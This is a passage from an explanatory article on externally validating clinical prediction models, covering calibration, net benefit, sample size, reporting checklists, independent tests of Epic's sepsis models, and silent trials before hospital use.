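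Taking one score per stay overstates the model's performance because it discards false alerts earlier in the stays of patients who later develop sepsis. Patients without sepsis also had a median stay of only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, which left little time for a false alert. The hourly method is closer to what a nurse experiences, but its results depend on the chosen time windows. Tuttle and colleagues consider neither method sufficient alone.

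Testers must also decide how to handle missing data. If the developer has specified what the model should do when a laboratory result is missing, Riley and colleagues recommend that testers evaluate that procedure. Most developers have not, so testers may have to try several plausible procedures, such as estimating the result from the patient's other data. Dropping incomplete records is risky in hospital data. Doctors order lactate tests mostly for patients they are worried about, so a validation restricted to patients with a lactate result would leave out many of the people the model is supposed to screen.

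Finally, the testers repeat the measurements in subgroups, such as age bands, ethnic groups and hospital units. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Houterman, 2026) proposes also grouping patients by how closely they resemble the development data, as estimated by a neural network. In the paper's experiments, performance varied substantially between these groups, sometimes enough to change the conclusion of the validation. A poor overall result may come from a minority of patients who differ from the development data, in which case a hospital could decide not to use the model for them.

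### Reading the calibration slope

An AUROC shows how well the model ranks the new patients. To check whether its probabilities are right, testers usually fit a line to the predictions and outcomes:

$$\text{logit}(\text{observed risk}) = a + b \times \text{logit}(\text{predicted risk})$$

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). "Observed risk" means the rate of events among patients with a given prediction, because nobody can observe one patient's risk. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) uses the same equation, with Greek letters for the intercept a and the slope b.

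With perfect calibration, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, which is typical of overfitting. For example, if a is 0 and b is 0.72, about 83% of patients with a predicted risk of 90% would have the event, as would about 17% of those with a predicted risk of 10%. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are too close together. The intercept moves all the risks in one direction. If b is 1 and a is −0.7, the true odds are about half the predicted odds.

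Riley and colleagues tested a model for death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients and found a calibration slope of 0.72, where the ideal is 1. The ratio of observed to expected deaths (O/E) was 1.01, so the model predicted the total number of deaths almost exactly. It was accurate for patients with predicted risks up to 15% but overestimated the risk above 20%. It might still be useful, because a doctor would probably treat a patient with a 40% risk of death in the same way as one with a 30% risk. In their breast cancer example, the slope of 1.10 was close to ideal, but 27% more patients had a recurrence than the model predicted.

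They therefore want testers to report both numbers along with a smooth calibration curve. Many papers plot only the average for each tenth of the patients. In the heart attack example, nine of the ten groups had predicted risks below 20%, so such a plot would have hidden the range where the model was most wrong.

### Net benefit

Calibration and AUROC do not take into account what a false alert costs. Net benefit does:

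$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Here TP is the number of true alerts, FP the number of false alerts, n the number of patients, and t the risk at which a clinician would act. The fraction t/(1 − t) is the weight given to a false alert relative to a true one. A clinician who would act at a 10% risk accepts nine false alerts for each true one, so the weight is one-ninth.

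In the earlier example of a hospital with 10,000 patients and 500 cases of sepsis, the model raises 400 true and 950 false alerts. If clinicians would act at a 10% risk of sepsis, the net benefit is 0.040 − 0.095 × 0.111, or about 0.029. This is equivalent to finding about 290 cases with no false alerts. If the action were riskier and clinicians would take it only at a 30% risk, the net benefit would be 0.040 − 0.095 × 0.429, or about zero, so the hospital would do about as well without the model.

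Net benefit is always zero when the threshold equals the positive predictive value (PPV), here just under 30%. At the hospital where 1% of patients have sepsis, the model produces 80 true and 990 false alerts, so its net benefit at a 10% threshold is slightly negative.

These calculations keep the alerts the same and vary only the weight given to a false one. In a full analysis, testers also set the alert threshold to t, recount the alerts for each value of t, and plot the results as a decision curve. They compare the model with acting on nobody, which has a net benefit of zero, and with acting on everybody. The breast cancer model had a positive net benefit at thresholds up to 79%, but below 38% it was no better than treating every patient. Riley and colleagues want clinicians and patients to help choose the relevant thresholds before the analysis, so that nobody can pick the part of the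 curve where the model looks best.

Net benefit counts every true alert as a benefit, even if no nurse responds or earlier treatment doesn't help. It is therefore better for ruling out a useless model than for proving that a promising one will help patients.

### How many patients a test needs

A small validation study can make a model look better or worse than it is. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed rate ranged from about 60% to 100%.

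To estimate O/E with a chosen precision, testers need

$$n = \frac{1-\varphi}{\varphi \times SE^2}$$

patients, where φ is the share who have the event. As Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, specify, SE is the standard error of the logarithm of O/E and not of O/E itself.

A hospital might want a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 1.25 for the ratio of observed to predicted sepsis cases when the true ratio is 1. The standard error of the log ratio must then be about 0.114, which is the natural logarithm of 1.25 (0.223) divided by 1.96. If 5% of patients develop sepsis, the hospital needs about 1,470 patients, of whom about 73 will have sepsis. At a prevalence of 1%, it needs about 7,600 patients.

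The formula reproduces a published example by Riley and colleagues, who planned to test a model that predicts deterioration in patients with COVID-19. They expected 43% of patients to deteriorate and wanted a confidence interval 0.22 wide, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.056. With these values, the formula gives 423 patients, the number they report. But they needed 949 patients to estimate the calibration slope as precisely as they wanted, and a study has to meet the largest of its sample size requirements.

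Older rules of thumb set the minimum at 100 patients with the event and 100 without. In simulations from *External validation of clinical prediction models*, about 100 events gave a confidence interval only 0.09 wide for the C-statistic but 0.46 wide for the calibration slope. A study of that size can measure fairly well how a model ranks patients by risk but still miss serious miscalibration.

Measures of alert performance, such as sensitivity and PPV, may need even more patients. Whittle and colleagues suggest a confidence interval no wider than ten percentage points for these measures. By their formulas, the hospital with 5% prevalence would need about 2,400 patients to measure its PPV of 30% that precisely, and about 4,900 for its sensitivity of 80%. Each subgroup needs its own sample of this size, so a hospital that wants reliable results for a small ethnic group may have to pool its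 data with other hospitals.

### TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI

The TRIPOD+AI checklist, which updated the TRIPOD reporting guideline in 2024, helps readers judge an external validation study. Under its 27 items, authors should describe where the data came from, who the patients were, how they defined the outcome, why they chose the sample size and how they handled missing data. They should also report performance with confidence intervals, explain how they addressed fairness between groups, and say whether others can obtain the data and code.

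PROBAST+AI, from 2025, is for assessing studies that have already been written up. It has 16 questions about model development and 18 about testing, grouped into four domains: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. Assessors also judge whether the study fits the patients and setting they care about. The original PROBAST already asked whether every predictor would be available when clinicians use the model, and whether the people who determined the outcome knew the predictors. Both questions help uncover a model that detects a doctor's suspicion instead of the disease.

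A paper can satisfy every item of TRIPOD+AI and still report a model that nobody should use. Dutta and colleagues followed the guideline and reported, among other results, a threshold at which nearly nine in ten alerts were false. Likewise, a low risk of bias means that a reader can trust the performance figures, but the performance may still be poor. The checklists also do not guarantee that anyone has tried the model elsewhere. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026) criticizes most guidelines for only asking authors to comment on generalizability in the discussion section.

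### How many published models pass through these steps

Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025), in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, estimate that researchers had published nearly 250,000 articles developing clinical prediction models by 2024. They examined a random sample of 109 articles from 1995 to 2020 on regression models. Only 14 (13%) included an external validation, and 31 (28%) gave any information on calibration. The final model was presented in 37 (34%), and other researchers can hardly test a model without this.

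The share of models that are externally validated varies between fields. *Trends in the conduct and reporting of clinical prediction model development* found that it stayed at around 10% among 579 models built from health records between 2009 and 2019. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* found that over 90% of models had no external validation. The share is higher for kidney injury in intensive care, where one-third of studies included external validation, mostly because researchers can test their models on public databases. Researchers rely on a small number of these databases, so repeated tests on them add less evidence than the same number of tests on different databases would.

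Some of these counts miss validations published in later papers, but such validations are uncommon. Arshi and colleagues cite a study of 127 models in which the probability of external validation within five years was 16%.

Existing validations are often weak. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with acute on chronic liver failure*, a 2026 review, reports 1,417 assessments with the original PROBAST, of which 7 gave a rating of low risk of bias. Common faults were too few deaths and poor handling of incomplete follow-up, and about 90% of the validations did not assess calibration. In *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, reviewers using PROBAST+AI judged 64 of 84 studies to be at high risk of bias in development and 50 in evaluation.

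Strict scoring partly explains such figures. *Machine learning prediction models for deep vein thrombosis in hospitalized patients* reports that one "no" or "probably no" among the original tool's 20 questions put a whole domain at high risk, and one such domain prevented an overall rating of low risk. A fairly good study can therefore be rated at high risk. Results also differ by field. In *Predictive modelling approaches for childhood diarrhoeal disease*, reviewers rated 10 of 15 models at low risk.

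Reporting only AUROC can make a model look successful in external validation even when its predicted risks are inaccurate. *Prediction models for adverse events from prostate cancer curative radiotherapy* found that most models still ranked patients adequately in external data, but the few studies that measured calibration slopes showed that the predicted risks were inaccurate in those data.

### Whether a model is ever validated

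Even a large and careful study describes one set of patients at one time. Van Calster and Steyerberg's team argue that nobody should call a model "validated", because patients and measurement methods differ between hospitals and change over the years. They cite a model for predicting COVID-19 deaths that researchers tested in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. Its average C-statistic was 0.77, but the expected range in a new cohort was 0.63 to 0.87. The expected range for O/E was 0.23 to 1.89, so a hospital might see between about a quarter and almost twice the predicted number of deaths.

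Time has a similar effect. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. In Great Britain and Ireland, its average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6% between 2001 and 2011, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The C-statistic showed no steady decline, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the growing overprediction.

Van Calster and Steyerberg's team conclude that researchers should validate models more, and in many places, and that each hospital should test a model locally before using it. They question some journals' rule that every paper on a new model must include an external validation, since authors can pick a dataset that gives a favorable result. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) are also concerned, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, that this requirement can mislead.

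Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) drew a more radical conclusion from the same kind of evidence in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*. They propose "recurring local validation", in which each hospital tests the model on its own past records, runs it silently on current patients, fine-tunes it with the results, and repeats the test at intervals after launch. Many models use inputs that reflect how a hospital organizes care, so they should not be expected to work everywhere. They write that if a readmission model did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. They also note that Epic responded to criticism of its sepsis model by announcing that it would tune the model to each hospital. Any external validation done before such tuning was of a somewhat different model from the one the hospital then uses.

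This dispute is partly about what "external validation" means. A hospital that tests a model it bought is doing external validation in the usual sense, and Youssef and colleagues present their proposal as a better application of the idea. Sperrin and colleagues had already argued that a hospital in London needs results from its own patients. They had also accepted that a model may not need external validation if its developers built it on a large dataset from the population it will serve and did a thorough internal validation.

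The proposal is less convincing as a replacement for tests elsewhere. A regulator has to decide before a product goes on sale, and a hospital choosing between three products needs evidence before it installs one. Small hospitals may also have too few cases. At 1% prevalence, a hospital with 3,000 admissions a year would need two and a half years to collect the 7,600 patients for a reasonably precise O/E, and the model or the patients might have changed by then. If a model has performed similarly in many comparable hospitals, a small hospital can rely on their results.

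Youssef and colleagues also see local testing as useful because it captures how clinicians respond to a model. Clinicians do not see the output during the silent phase, so testing can capture their responses only after launch. Testing after launch is difficult in another way, because a correct alert looks like a false alarm if staff act on it and prevent the event.

Most later work combines the two approaches. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, emphasize local evaluation. *From bedside to bench* (2026) calls external validation essential for any tool that leaves its development setting and adds that researchers must repeat it as care changes. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) proposes matching the tests to where hospitals will use the model and how much harm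 an error could do. Under that rule, a hospital that built its own model could use it after temporal validation and a silent trial, and would need tests in other hospitals only once one of them wanted to adopt it. A vendor that sells to hundreds of hospitals would need those tests before the first sale.

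## What independent validation found: the Epic sepsis models

Epic's first sepsis model was running in hundreds of US hospitals before any independent team had published a test of it. Epic built version 1 from about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs such as vital signs and laboratory results, and it scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan became curious about such tools after his health system asked him to chair a committee on machine learning. The health system had licensed the sepsis model, which Epic described to customers as highly accurate.

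Singh and his colleagues published their test in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. They examined 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, and found sepsis in 2,552 of them (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's internal documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's threshold of 6, sensitivity was 33%, specificity was 83% and positive predictive value was 12%. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 1,709 cases of sepsis.

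The model flagged the other 843 cases, but in 660 of these the patient received antibiotics in time anyway, meaning before sepsis began or within three hours afterward. That leaves 183 cases in which an alert might have sped up treatment, or about one in every 38 hospitalizations with an alert. These 183 are 7% of all septic patients. Pew Charitable Trusts misreports the 7% as the share of septic patients with late antibiotics whom the model found. That share was about one in five, since roughly 680 others also got late antibiotics without an alert.

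### Why Epic's figure was higher

In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Malcom reports that Singh gave two reasons for the gap. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model built this way learns to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians recognize and when they recognize them. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, but did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis.

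Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much timing matters. They used the highest score up to a cutoff time in each of 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, then varied the cutoff.

| Scores that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
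| Scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from after sepsis had begun, when a prediction is no longer useful. The third row excludes scores from after staff had ordered a lactate test, blood culture, antibiotics or fluids. In 85% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, staff had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the criteria. Version 1 uses antibiotics as an input, so its score can rise because a doctor has already started treatment.

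Some of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 occurred because the hospital has less data about a patient early in the stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by more (0.15 against 0.09), which suggests that the model depended partly on doctors' suspicions. Whatever the cause, Epic's model ranked patients no better than chance during the hours when a warning would have been most useful.

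### Epic's reply

Epic objected that Michigan's threshold was low. The company said it would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, but ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic also said the study had ignored the threshold tuning that each hospital has to do before using the model. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich also quotes Epic's argument that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

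The objection about the threshold is weak. The AUROC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold, and Michigan's choice of 6 was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but the model would have missed more cases than the 67% it already missed. The 183 patients are a better argument, though a hospital would have to decide whether finding them justified all the other alerts. MedCity News (2021) reported a concern that each warning left nurses wondering whether they were failing the patient.

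Epic also denied that the model was secret, pointing out that customers' administrators could see its formula and inputs and that customers could read its accuracy figures on a company website. This answers part of the complaint, but a website for customers does not resolve the researchers' objection that the performance documents were confidential and that no journal had reviewed them.

Michigan may also have been a hard place to test the model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists results from nine other hospitals in one network, where version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest figures came from hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and the two highest from hospitals where fewer than 5% did. The model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses,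 according to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, perhaps because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients. Still, the model's AUROC was below Epic's range at all nine hospitals.

Alerts from version 1 jumped across 24 hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though those hospitals had fewer patients, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

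### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports from company documents that Epic had adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before use. Version 2 combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by earlier ones. Epic sets the design and inputs, and training on the hospital's past records determines the details. Patel and colleagues note that Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters for this training. Two hospitals that train locally end up with different models, so good results at one are evidence for Epic's method more than for the model the other will run.

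In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. Each system had fitted the model to its own patients and was using it for live alerts. Version 1 kept running in the background, so the team could compare the two on the same patients. Version 2 did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2, so this time the independent results roughly agreed with the developer's.

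For the other measures, the team chose the threshold at each site that gave 60% sensitivity.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
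| PPV per score, over four hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The thresholds differ so much that a hospital cannot safely copy another's. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more than 40% of its sepsis cases, and possibly far more. The model did best at the two systems where most sepsis began in the emergency department. Sepsis that develops later in a stay is probably harder to predict, because patients who are already seriously ill have abnormal readings for many reasons.

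At Michigan, the PPV was 13%, almost the same as the 12% that Singh's team found for version 1. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that nurses there would see about the same share of false alerts as before. Sensitivity was higher, at 60% compared with 33%, meaning the model found a larger share of sepsis cases.

The 60% sensitivity excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis within their first hour and had no blood count by then. The study left them out because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour unless a blood count is available. They made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, sensitivity at Michigan falls to about 42%. Many of them may have been obviously ill on arrival, in which case staff did not need the model to find them.

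The live alerts could also have made the model look better than it was. The study counted patients as septic only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to do both. The share of patients with sepsis did not change after the hospitals introduced version 2, so this effect was probably small.

Version 2 seems to depend much less than version 1 on doctors already suspecting sepsis. When Wong's team counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. Among the cases the model detected, the typical alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first such order, depending on the site.

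### Why the PPV falls to 2% to 4%

The last two rows of the table describe the same model and patients. The first row counts each encounter once, and its outcome is whether a flagged patient developed sepsis at any later time in the stay. The second counts every score, and its outcome is whether sepsis began within the next four hours.

Suppose a patient's score passes the threshold at noon on Monday and stays above it until sepsis begins at noon on Wednesday. Counting by encounter gives one correct alert, while counting by score gives 192 high scores, one every 15 minutes, of which only the 16 from the last four hours are correct. The other 176 count as false positives even though the patient developed sepsis. Patients who stay above the threshold for days and never develop sepsis add hundreds more.

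The same result follows from the formula for PPV, where prevalence now means the share of scores that come within four hours before sepsis. The published sensitivity and specificity imply that this share was only about three in 1,000. At such a low prevalence, nearly all high scores are false alarms, even with a specificity of 96%. The four systems would have had to check between 24 and 69 high scores to find one patient who became septic within four hours, or between 21 and 35 to find one who did so within 12 hours.

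The 2021 study found the same effect in version 1. Singh estimated that staff who responded only to a patient's first alert would evaluate eight people for each case of sepsis (Healthcare Innovation gives 15). If they reevaluated the patient every time the score exceeded 6 to look for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 evaluations per case.

The figure a hospital should use depends on how staff respond to an alert. If they put the patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, the relevant figure is the PPV per encounter, 13% to 26%. If they order tests and antibiotics at once, the four-hour figure is more informative because they need to know whether sepsis is imminent. However, the four-hour figure overstates the workload alerts would create for nurses, because few hospitals would show a new alert every 15 minutes.

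### What silencing does

Wong's team also simulated suppressing further alerts for eight hours after each one. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, which were most frequent just after admission, but most of the remaining ones were still false. Suppression removes repeated alerts but doesn't make the model better at identifying patients with sepsis.

Muting alerts can also hide useful ones. Tuttle and colleagues ran version 2 silently near Boston, without fitting it to local patients, and found six false alerts for every true one when they counted by patient and 24 when they counted by prediction. The AUROC by prediction was only 0.62, and it fell to 0.53 when they muted alerts for eight hours. Nearly three-quarters of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, so a false alarm in the first hour could mute the model for much of that time.

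The harm is probably smaller than the fall to 0.53 suggests. A nurse who has seen the first alert knows the patient may be at risk and may keep watching. But if she dismissed it because the patient looked well, she would get no second warning when the patient got worse. A hospital could reduce this risk by letting a large rise in the score trigger another alert while alerts are silenced, but neither team tested that.

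### Three definitions of sepsis

Epic trained version 2 to predict Sepsis-3, the definition researchers use most. Dutta and colleagues fitted the model to about 250,000 past encounters in their nine hospitals. They then ran it silently on 198,494 encounters, which they used to compare Sepsis-3 with two other definitions.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Research | Hospital quality reporting | Public health surveillance |
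| Sepsis begins with | A culture or antibiotics | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | A culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction |
| Cases | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| PPV at a balanced threshold | 11% | 7% | 6% |
| Median warning time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, but its PPV was higher under Sepsis-3, by which more than twice as many patients count as septic. A hospital that wants to improve its official quality scores could therefore reach a different conclusion from the same test than one that wants to treat infections sooner. The difference in warning time may matter most, because 1.4 hours is little time to examine a patient, get test results and start treatment.

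The AUROC of 0.89 also depends heavily on easy cases. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and a model can easily rank a minor injury below pneumonia. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. For predictions over eight hours, it was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The PPV never exceeded 50%, even at thresholds that very few patients reached.

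When Dutta's team counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, which looks like the problem that Kamran and colleagues found in version 1. But the blood culture and antibiotic cutoffs caused no such fall, and in the four systems that Wong's team studied, the lactate cutoff lowered the AUROC by at most 0.02.

One possible explanation is that the cutoff changed the mix of patients. The area under the precision-recall curve, a summary of PPV across all thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in the same analysis. A model that had only lost information would do worse on both measures. If the remaining patients were sicker and more alike, sepsis would be more common among them, which would raise PPV, but they would be harder to rank. The result still justifies checking lactate orders in a local test, but it is weak evidence that version 2 only repeats what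 doctors already suspect.

### Epic's other models

Patel and colleagues combined 22 external validation studies of Epic's predictive tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients.

| Tool | Studies | Pooled AUROC | Epic's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index (intensive care transfer or death) | 7 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
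| End-of-life care index | 3 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

None of these averages exceeded 0.79. Two other tools, each evaluated in only one study, scored higher, with 0.84 for predicting admission from the emergency department and 0.89 for predicting death in intensive care. The Deterioration Index performed almost exactly as Epic had reported, so Epic's figures are not always too high.

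The averages combine very different results from different groups of patients. The readmission model had an AUROC of 0.76 at one hospital in North Carolina and 0.51, no better than chance, among patients going home on intravenous antibiotics. An AUROC also gives little information about how well alerts will work. In a seven-hospital study of the Deterioration Index, the AUROC was 0.80, but alerts at a threshold of 41 identified only half of the patients who deteriorated and had a PPV of 6%. Raising the threshold to 54 increased the PPV to 14% but halved the sensitivity.

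The sepsis average of 0.65 is based on three studies and 922,754 patients, but only two health systems. Two of the studies come from Michigan Medicine and cover overlapping dates, and the third covers the network of nine hospitals.

Epic objected that the analysis mostly covers its first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic also pointed out that hospitals can fit the current sepsis model to their own patients, and that Wong's team had validated it independently. The objection is fair for sepsis, because all three studies tested version 1. But sites still differed after fitting the model locally, with thresholds ranging from 14 to 37.

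Many hospitals were still using version 1 four years after the Michigan study, so the criticism of that version still applied to them. Epic told Dutta's team that 125 organizations were running version 1 in May 2025 and 78 were running version 2. Wong's team reports that by August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

Several teams have now tested version 2, although it is much more complex than version 1. A validation needs only the model's scores and the patients' outcomes, which a hospital has once the model is running. An editorial published with the 2021 study had warned that hospitals might be unable to validate more complex models themselves.

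### A model that moved to another health system

Wong's team notes that version 2 of Epic's model generally performed worse than Sepsis Watch and San Diego's COMPOSER did in their published results. Duke Health developed Sepsis Watch for its own hospitals in North Carolina. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio, in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*.

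That comparison favors Sepsis Watch but is not conclusive, because nobody ran the two models on the same patients. The Summa study is also external but not fully independent, because its authors include people from Duke who helped bring Sepsis Watch into use. Still, when Epic's customers adopted version 1, they lacked this kind of test, done in a community system before a model is recommended there.

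### Whether patients did better

Epic says its system has helped clinicians save thousands of lives, Healthcare Innovation reports. The main published support is Cull and colleagues' 2023 before-and-after study of version 1 at a single center. Among patients with a score of at least 5 who had not yet received suitable antibiotics, mortality fell from 24.3% to 15.9% after the hospital introduced the alert. After adjustment, the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower.

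This is a very large effect for a model that often fails to find sepsis before doctors do. Dutta and colleagues point out that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that a hospital running a sepsis campaign may start to diagnose milder cases. Mortality among recorded cases would then fall even if no additional patient survived. Kamran and colleagues cite another study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when the hospital used Epic's model.

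A randomized comparison can separate the effect of an alert from other changes in care. Tarabichi and colleagues ran one in an emergency department in 2022, sending sepsis warnings to pharmacists as well as doctors, and reported that patients received antibiotics sooner. The pharmacists' involvement may have mattered as much as the score. Neither Wong's team nor Dutta's measured whether alerts from version 2 reduced deaths.

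## Testing in the hospital before use

The performance of Epic's sepsis models varied so much between health systems that a hospital cannot tell from published results how well a model will work on its own wards. The hospital has to test the model after buying or building it and before relying on it. The order of the tests matters because each can expose faults that the earlier ones miss.

| Step | Faults that earlier steps cannot reveal |
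|---|---|
| Match local data to the model's inputs | Wrong units, missing or mislabeled measurements |
| Run the model on past records | Poor ranking or calibration among local patients |
| Run it silently on current patients | Data that arrive late or in a different form |
| Choose a threshold and check subgroups | More alerts than staff can answer, or groups whose cases the model misses |
| Plan the response | Alerts that nobody owns or that doctors would not act on |
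| Pilot on a few wards | Ignored alerts, over-reliance, unexpected work |
| Compare patients with and without alerts | No benefit, or harm |

*AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), sets out a similar sequence. CHAI's members include health systems, patient groups and technology companies.

### Matching local data to the model's inputs

Lactate values are about nine times as large in milligrams per deciliter as in millimoles per liter. If a laboratory reports the first unit and the model was built for the second, the model may score healthy patients as critically ill without any error message. Staff can catch this by comparing each value that reaches the model with the value in the chart for a few dozen patients.

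Hospitals also need to check when each input becomes available. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) points out that a model built on test results may lack its key inputs until a doctor suspects the disease and orders the tests. Such a model may still help grade patients whose condition staff have already recognized, but hospitals should not use it to find unrecognized cases.

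Once the inputs match, the hospital can run the model on its past records, as in any external validation. But archived records are tidier than live ones. If a nurse takes a blood pressure at 8:00 and enters it at 10:00, the archive may list it under 8:00. In a test on past records, the model would then get the reading two hours earlier than it would on the ward.

### Running the model silently

In a silent evaluation, the model scores current patients through the hospital's live data feeds, but clinicians do not see the scores. The hospital learns how late data arrive, how often inputs are missing and how many patients get no score. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running custom models inside a record system, adds that a silent run can uncover a badly chosen study group. Developers sometimes exclude past patients for reasons that emerged only later in the stay, but a live model has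 to score such patients too.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which ones will need surgery for a blockage. On a random fifth of the original images, held back for testing, the AUROC was 0.90. From August to December 2020, the team ran the model silently on 523 new kidneys. It classified every kidney as obstructed, and the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

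The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and differed in which kidney was affected. Adding age and kidney side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were jpegs and the new ones were pngs. When the team saved the new images as jpegs, the AUROC rose to 0.84. After the team retrained the model on both sets of images, it scored 0.92 on a further 711 kidneys. More testing on the original images would not have found the fault, because they were in the same format as the images the model had learned from.

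A silent run has to last long enough to produce a useful number of outcomes. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month test of a length-of-stay model at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The hospital ran the model on 1,052 admissions to its heart services and calculated the results month by month. Every patient has a length of stay, so each admission contributed a result. A hospital testing a sepsis model would need many more admissions, because only some patients develop sepsis.

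Hospitals have little guidance on how to test models before use. In *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, Tikhomirov and colleagues found 75 silent evaluations published between 2015 and 2025, but no formal guidelines for conducting them. Nearly all the papers reported AUROC, PPV or similar metrics, but far fewer compared the model's output with a clinical assessment made on the spot.

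That omission matters a lot for sepsis, because a silent alert for a patient whose infection nobody noticed will count as a false alarm unless someone examines the patient or reads the chart. If the reviewer finds an untreated infection, the reviewer has to tell the patient's clinicians, which ends the silent evaluation for that patient.

### Choosing a threshold that staff can handle

The silent run also shows how many alerts each threshold would have produced, and McCradden and colleagues list threshold selection among its purposes. The expected number is

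$$\text{alerts} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{cases}}{\text{PPV}}$$

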